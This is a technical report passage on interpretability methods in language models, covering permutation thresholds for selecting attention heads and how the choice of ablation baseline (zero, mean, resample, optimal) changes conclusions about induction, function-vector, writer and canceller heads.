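The number of shared heads also doesn't reflect how important a change is. With a cut-off of 20, the overlap falls by one whether the most important head drops out or the heads ranked 20 and 21 swap places. It is more informative to report how much of the total score the shared heads account for, along with the scores just above and below the cut-off.

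### Setting a threshold by permutation

A permutation test selects heads by a score threshold instead of taking a fixed number. The experimenter randomly breaks the link under study, recalculates the scores, and repeats this many times to see how high they get by chance. For the procedure of Todd and colleagues, this means shuffling which mean activation is paired with which task.

1. For each head, insert the mean from every task into the shuffled prompts of every task, and store the changes in probability. With 18 tasks, 25 prompts per task and 448 heads, this takes 18 × 18 × 25 × 448 = 3,628,800 patched runs, 18 times as many as usual.

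2. Assign the 18 means to the 18 tasks at random. Antonym prompts might get the country-capital mean, for example.

3. Use the stored results to calculate every head's AIE under this assignment, and write down the highest.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times. The threshold is the value that the highest score exceeds in only 5 percent of the rounds.

The test covers 448 heads at once, so it uses the highest score in each round. If each head had its own 5 percent threshold, about 22 heads would pass by chance, more than twice the number that Todd and colleagues kept.

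If a head passes the threshold, the right task's mean helps more than randomly assigned means would explain. A head that carries only the template should fail, because its mean is about the same for every task, and a head that the model needs for all tasks might fail too. The test is also somewhat strict when the collection contains related tasks, since the synonym mean may help with antonyms.

Zhang and Nanda's two-standard-deviation rule identifies heads whose effects stand out from the rest, but it doesn't test whether those effects exceed the noise. If the effects were normally distributed, the rule would select six or seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads even when no head had any real effect.

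Another permutation test can check whether the kind of null prompt matters. The experimenter would keep the task-conditioned means and the queries fixed and measure every head's CIE with two null prompts that differ in their demonstrations, such as one with shuffled labels and one with no demonstrations. Each null prompt gives a top-20 list, and the experimenter counts the heads the two lists share. The experimenter then swaps the two results for a random selection of about half the queries, always for all heads together, and makes new lists from the mixed data. If the kind of null prompt doesn't matter, the swaps should not systematically change the overlap. For example, if the original lists share 13 heads but the mixed lists usually share 16 to 18, the null prompt has changed the ranking. If the mixed lists usually share 12 to 15, noise explains the difference.

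## Does the value used to remove a head change the verdict?

An ablation replaces a head's output on an informative prompt with a baseline activation to test whether the model needs that head. Researchers mainly use four kinds of baseline value. In the table, p is the prompt under study, a(h,p) is the output of head h on it, and r is a prompt from a reference set that the experimenter chooses.

| Ablation | What replaces a(h,p) |
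|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | (1/N) × the sum of a(h,r) over the N reference prompts |
| Resample | a(h,r) for one randomly drawn reference prompt r |
| Optimal | c*, the constant c that minimizes the average of L(c,p) over the prompts under study |

L(c,p) measures how far the model's output on p moves from its normal output when the head is fixed at c. Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. No formula gives c* directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

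### What each value keeps

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information in a component that varies across the reference set, and keep what is constant. The choice of reference set therefore matters as much as the choice between a mean and a single sample.

Suppose again that a head's output is the sum of a format part f, a task part t, a query part q and a remainder e. If we ignore e, each replacement leaves the following.

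| Replacement | What the model still receives from the head |
|---|---|
| Zero | nothing |
| Mean over informative prompts for the same task | f + t |
| Mean over informative prompts for many tasks | f + the average of their task parts |
| Mean over null prompts in the same template | f |
| Output on another informative prompt for the same task | f + t + the wrong query part |
| Output on a null prompt with another query | f + the wrong query part |
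| Optimal constant | whatever best preserves the output, possibly including f and t |

A head's mean activation over null instructions preserves only information about the template. Its mean over shuffled-label prompts also preserves information about the set of outputs, because those prompts still list ten capitals.

Setting a head's output to zero may lower accuracy even if the head carried nothing about the task. The head may add a similar large vector to the residual stream whatever the text, one that later layers have learned to work with. Removing it can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, which may cause the later layers to malfunction.

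### A format head and a task head

In this example with invented numbers, each head's output has a format, a task and a query component. One unit of each raises the log-odds of "Paris" by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, respectively. With the head intact, the log-odds are 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92.

| Replacement | Format head's output | Probability of "Paris" | Task head's output | Probability of "Paris" |
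|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1, 1) | 0.92 | (0, 9, 1) | 0.92 |
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | 0.14 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.20 |
| Mean over null prompts | (4, 0, 0) | 0.86 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.20 |
| Mean over country-capital prompts | (4, 1, 0) | 0.90 | (0, 9, 0) | 0.90 |
| Output on a country-capital prompt about Japan | (4, 1, −1) | 0.88 | (0, 9, −1) | 0.88 |

The format head looks essential under zero ablation, where "Paris" drops to 0.14, but dispensable under either type of mean ablation. The zero-ablation result correctly shows that the model needs the format information, but it would mislead an experimenter looking for the heads that carry the task.

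The opposite error occurs when the task head's output is replaced with its mean over country-capital prompts. That mean still carries the task information, so the head seems not to matter. Only the mean over null prompts distinguishes the two heads.

Miller and colleagues describe a similar case in which the correct answer is known. Tracr is a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model reads a string and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries the token positions, which the program needs. These positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zeroing destroys them, which makes the connection look essential.

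An earlier benchmark tested three search methods based on resampling but counted this connection as part of the correct answer, so all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to test single connections and counted as correct only the connections the model needs under resampling. All three methods then recovered the correct answer perfectly.

### Lost information and misleading information

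Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. Deletion removes the information the head carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either because the new value suits a different prompt, as when an output from a prompt about Japan favors "Tokyo", or because it conflicts with what the other heads supply. An experimenter who wants to know how much a head matters is interested in deletion.

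Zero, mean and resample ablation all use a value that does not depend on the prompt under study, so all three delete everything specific to that prompt. Any difference between them must come from spoofing. The optimal constant has the least of it. If g(a) is the average loss with the head fixed at a, then

average loss under resampling = the average of g(a) over the values drawn ≥ the minimum of g = g(c*)

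Zero and the mean are single constants, so their loss cannot be below g(c*) either.

Li and Janson measured the gap in GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right person's name. They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from the same sentence with only the names changed.

| Ablation | Loss under the optimal constant as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
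|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing its output and two thirds of the damage from replacing it with a mean were avoidable. The rankings differ less than the sizes of the measured effects, except under zero ablation. Rankings of heads are therefore more reliable than estimates of how much accuracy depends on each head.

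Optimal ablation can make a head that reads the task from the demonstrations look dispensable. If every prompt under study demonstrates antonyms, the best constant will probably convey "antonyms" itself, so the model won't need the head to supply the task. Minimizing the loss over prompts for many tasks should largely prevent this, because a single constant can hardly convey all of them.

### Circuits that pass one test and fail another

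Researchers also have to choose an ablation value when they test a circuit, a set of components and connections that they believe carries out a task. They usually keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and check how much of the model's performance remains. In this test, ablation values replace the activations of most of the model.

The best-known circuit, which performs the name task in GPT-2 small, kept 87 percent of the difference between the two names' logits in its original test. That test replaced the other heads' outputs with their means over sentences containing three different names. Miller and colleagues found systematically lower scores when they resampled outputs from such sentences instead of averaging them. Ablating single connections rather than whole heads raised the scores, to a median well over 100 percent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. The score also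 rose steadily with the number of sentences in the mean, so the term "mean ablation" does not fully specify a test.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation suits one that only has to determine which name. By the same reasoning, an experimenter studying country-capital prompts has to decide whether the heads should account for the model answering with a capital at all, or only for which capital it gives.

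The replacement value can change a circuit's score drastically. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resampling to find circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function. Under mean ablation, the circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one for Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The replacement value seemed to matter more when the test ablated more connections, which suggests that a verdict on a single head depends less on this value than a verdict on a small circuit does.

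A change in statistical significance is harder to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied copying in five Pythia models. In the task, five random words appear twice in the prompt, and the model has to give the word that followed them the first time. This behavior defines induction heads. The researchers searched for circuits separately in different frequency bands, from rarer to more common words. They then added the connections found in only one band to a core shared by all the circuits and measured how much accuracy improved. The table shows the improvement on the band where the connections were found minus the average improvement on the other bands, in percentage points.

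| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The small advantage is significant in every model under resampling (p ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation (p ≥ 0.093). Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling rather than to a difference in how the model handles rare words.

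The mean-ablation figures are only weak evidence against specialization, since the advantage is larger in the three biggest models and fails the test because it varies more. The shared core alone is also at most 0.5 percent accurate in those models under mean ablation, so the improvements start from almost nothing. Zero ablation reduces the same models to near-zero accuracy, which leaves little room for an advantage. The better argument against specialization is that the added connections help the other bands nearly as much as their own. Under resampling, the other bands got 81 to 97 percent of the improvement.

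Some conclusions do hold when the replacement value changes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When they zeroed a task's own circuit, performance on that task fell only 0.7 or 5.4 points more than when they zeroed another task's circuit, depending on how they found the circuits. They repeated the experiments with mean ablation and report that their conclusions still hold. However, the circuits for different tasks overlapped mainly in feed-forward blocks, so the result is weaker evidence about attention heads.

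### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Researchers disagree about which attention heads in-context learning depends on. Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, were long the main candidates. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) defended this view in *Induction heads as an essential mechanism for pattern matching in in-context learning*. Yin and Steinhardt report that Crosbie and Shutova found that removing induction heads significantly lowers accuracy on prompts with demonstrations.

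Yin and Steinhardt tested this view against function-vector heads, the heads with the highest average indirect effect (AIE). They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2). They scored the heads on 26 of the 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues, then tested the ablations on the other 11 and eight new tasks. Each test prompt had ten demonstrations, and each task had 100 prompts.

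They removed between 1 and 20 percent of a model's heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, by replacing each head's output with its mean over the task data. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads, particularly in larger models. But removing induction heads still hurt more than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing the two kinds converged.

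Overlap between the induction heads and the function-vector heads could explain the convergence. Yin and Steinhardt count the top 2 percent of heads as function-vector heads, which is 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B. In most models, these heads are around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, or roughly ranks 50 to 100 in Pythia-6.9B. Removing the top 10 percent by induction score, or 102 heads, will therefore probably remove many of the function-vector heads as well.

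Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations but skipped any head in the top 2 percent on the other measure. As mentioned earlier, removing the remaining induction heads from the larger models then did no more damage than removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably. The two groups had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size. The paper plots these results without stating the drops as numbers, so the comparison with random heads is the clearest measure of their size.

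The ablation value does not seem to explain the disagreement. Yin and Steinhardt chose the mean to avoid the unusual states that zeros can cause, but they found the same pattern with zeros and with the output of a different, randomly chosen head. Their mean may even make function-vector heads look less important than they are, although these heads still mattered. If the mean is taken only over prompts for the task under test, it returns the task part to the model, as in the invented example.

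In the check with zeros, removing many heads does general damage. Removing random heads is meant to control for this, but that works only if their normal outputs are about as large as the induction heads' outputs. A stricter control would choose random heads whose outputs match the induction heads' in size.

The exclusion rule is a more serious weakness. It skips only the top 2 percent, so an induction head at the 92nd percentile for function vectors still counts as having no function-vector role. Such a head may have a low absolute score, since most heads score close to zero on both measures, but the rule does not fully separate the two groups. A head that does both jobs is also hard to assign, because any accuracy lost by removing it could come from the lost induction, the lost function vector or both.

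Induction heads and function-vector heads may overlap because of how they develop during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads have high induction scores earlier in training, which then decline, while Yin and Steinhardt found no head that made the opposite change. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the function-vector mechanism develops. They also consider that these heads may instead keep their induction function and add a second one. They object that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still reduces performance, but this argument again relies on the 2 percent cut-off.

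### Heads that favor the wrong label

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) separates heads that support the correct label (writers) from heads that suppress it (cancellers), whereas so far in this report a large effect has meant that a head helps. The experiments used two families of synthetic rules, hierarchical and modular, and Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four demonstrations and two possible labels. Wang tested heads on pairs of prompts and kept the heads that had a reliable and large enough effect in either direction.

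Wang then removed each group of heads on 500 new prompts per setting, replacing their outputs with either zeros or their mean outputs for the task. These are the accuracies in percent.

| Rule and model | Intact | Writers zeroed | Writers set to mean | Cancellers zeroed | Cancellers set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 61.4 | 62.0 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
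| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8 | 53.6 | 56.2 | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
| Modular, 1B | 54.6 | 31.2 | 63.4 | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2 | 55.6 | 63.0 | 59.8 | 56.0 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model on the modular rule, zeroing the eight writer heads cuts accuracy by 23 points, while setting them to their mean raises it by 9 points. Judged by accuracy, the heads are therefore essential under zero ablation but harmful under mean ablation. On the hierarchical rule, both ablations give the same verdict.

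Part of the explanation is that the intact models do little better than guessing. They reach only 55 to 61 percent accuracy, and guessing between two labels would give about 50. Many answers must be close to a tie, so a small change can flip them. Removing the writers lowers Wang's other measure, the average margin between the correct label and the wrong one, in all six settings under both values. Accuracy can still rise if the margin shrinks on prompts the model gets right comfortably and grows slightly on those it narrowly gets wrong.

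The accuracy of 31.2 percent is also suspiciously low. If zeroing only deleted information about the rule, and the model still chose between two balanced labels, accuracy should fall to about 50 percent. The much lower result suggests that the zeros themselves pushed the model towards wrong answers, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

One of Wang's main findings also depends on the value. In the smallest model on the hierarchical rule, zeroing the writers lowers the margin by 0.25 (in natural-log units), zeroing the cancellers raises it by 0.29, and zeroing both leaves it unchanged. An experimenter who removed all 14 heads together this way would conclude that they do nothing. Using means instead of zeros gives separate effects of −0.34 and +0.29 and a joint effect of −0.17 (95 percent interval −0.27 to −0.08), so the two groups still oppose each other but no longer cancel out.

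Wang also ranked every head by the size of its mean-ablation effect, ignoring direction, and counted how many heads of each kind were in the top 20. The counts cover all three models.

| Rule | Writers in the top 20s | Cancellers in the top 20s |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 1 of 27 | 9 of 14 |
| Modular | 16 of 27 | 1 of 13 |

Choosing 20 heads per model at random would find about two writers and one canceller for each rule. Mean ablation therefore does find important heads, but they are mostly cancellers for the hierarchical rule and mostly writers for the other. It would be wrong to assume that the top heads on the hierarchical rule help the model, because nearly all of those that Wang could classify do the opposite. Most of the top heads are neither writers nor cancellers, which together fill only 10 of the 60 places for one rule and 17 of the 60 for the other.

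Reporting the direction of each effect would avoid the first mistake, but the direction can change with the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, head 4 of layer 11 has the strongest direct cancelling effect on the output for both rules. When Wang zeroed this head on antonym prompts, the logit of the correct answer fell slightly, so the head helps on that task. Zeroing it on country-capital prompts made almost no difference.

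Wang did not select these heads with Todd and colleagues' procedure, so it is unclear how many cancellers a ranking by AIE would include. AIE is signed, so the ranking should exclude a head whose mean output lowers the probability of the right answer. A canceller could still be included if its output on shuffled prompts lowers that probability more than its mean output does, as happens with the heads that copy wrong labels.
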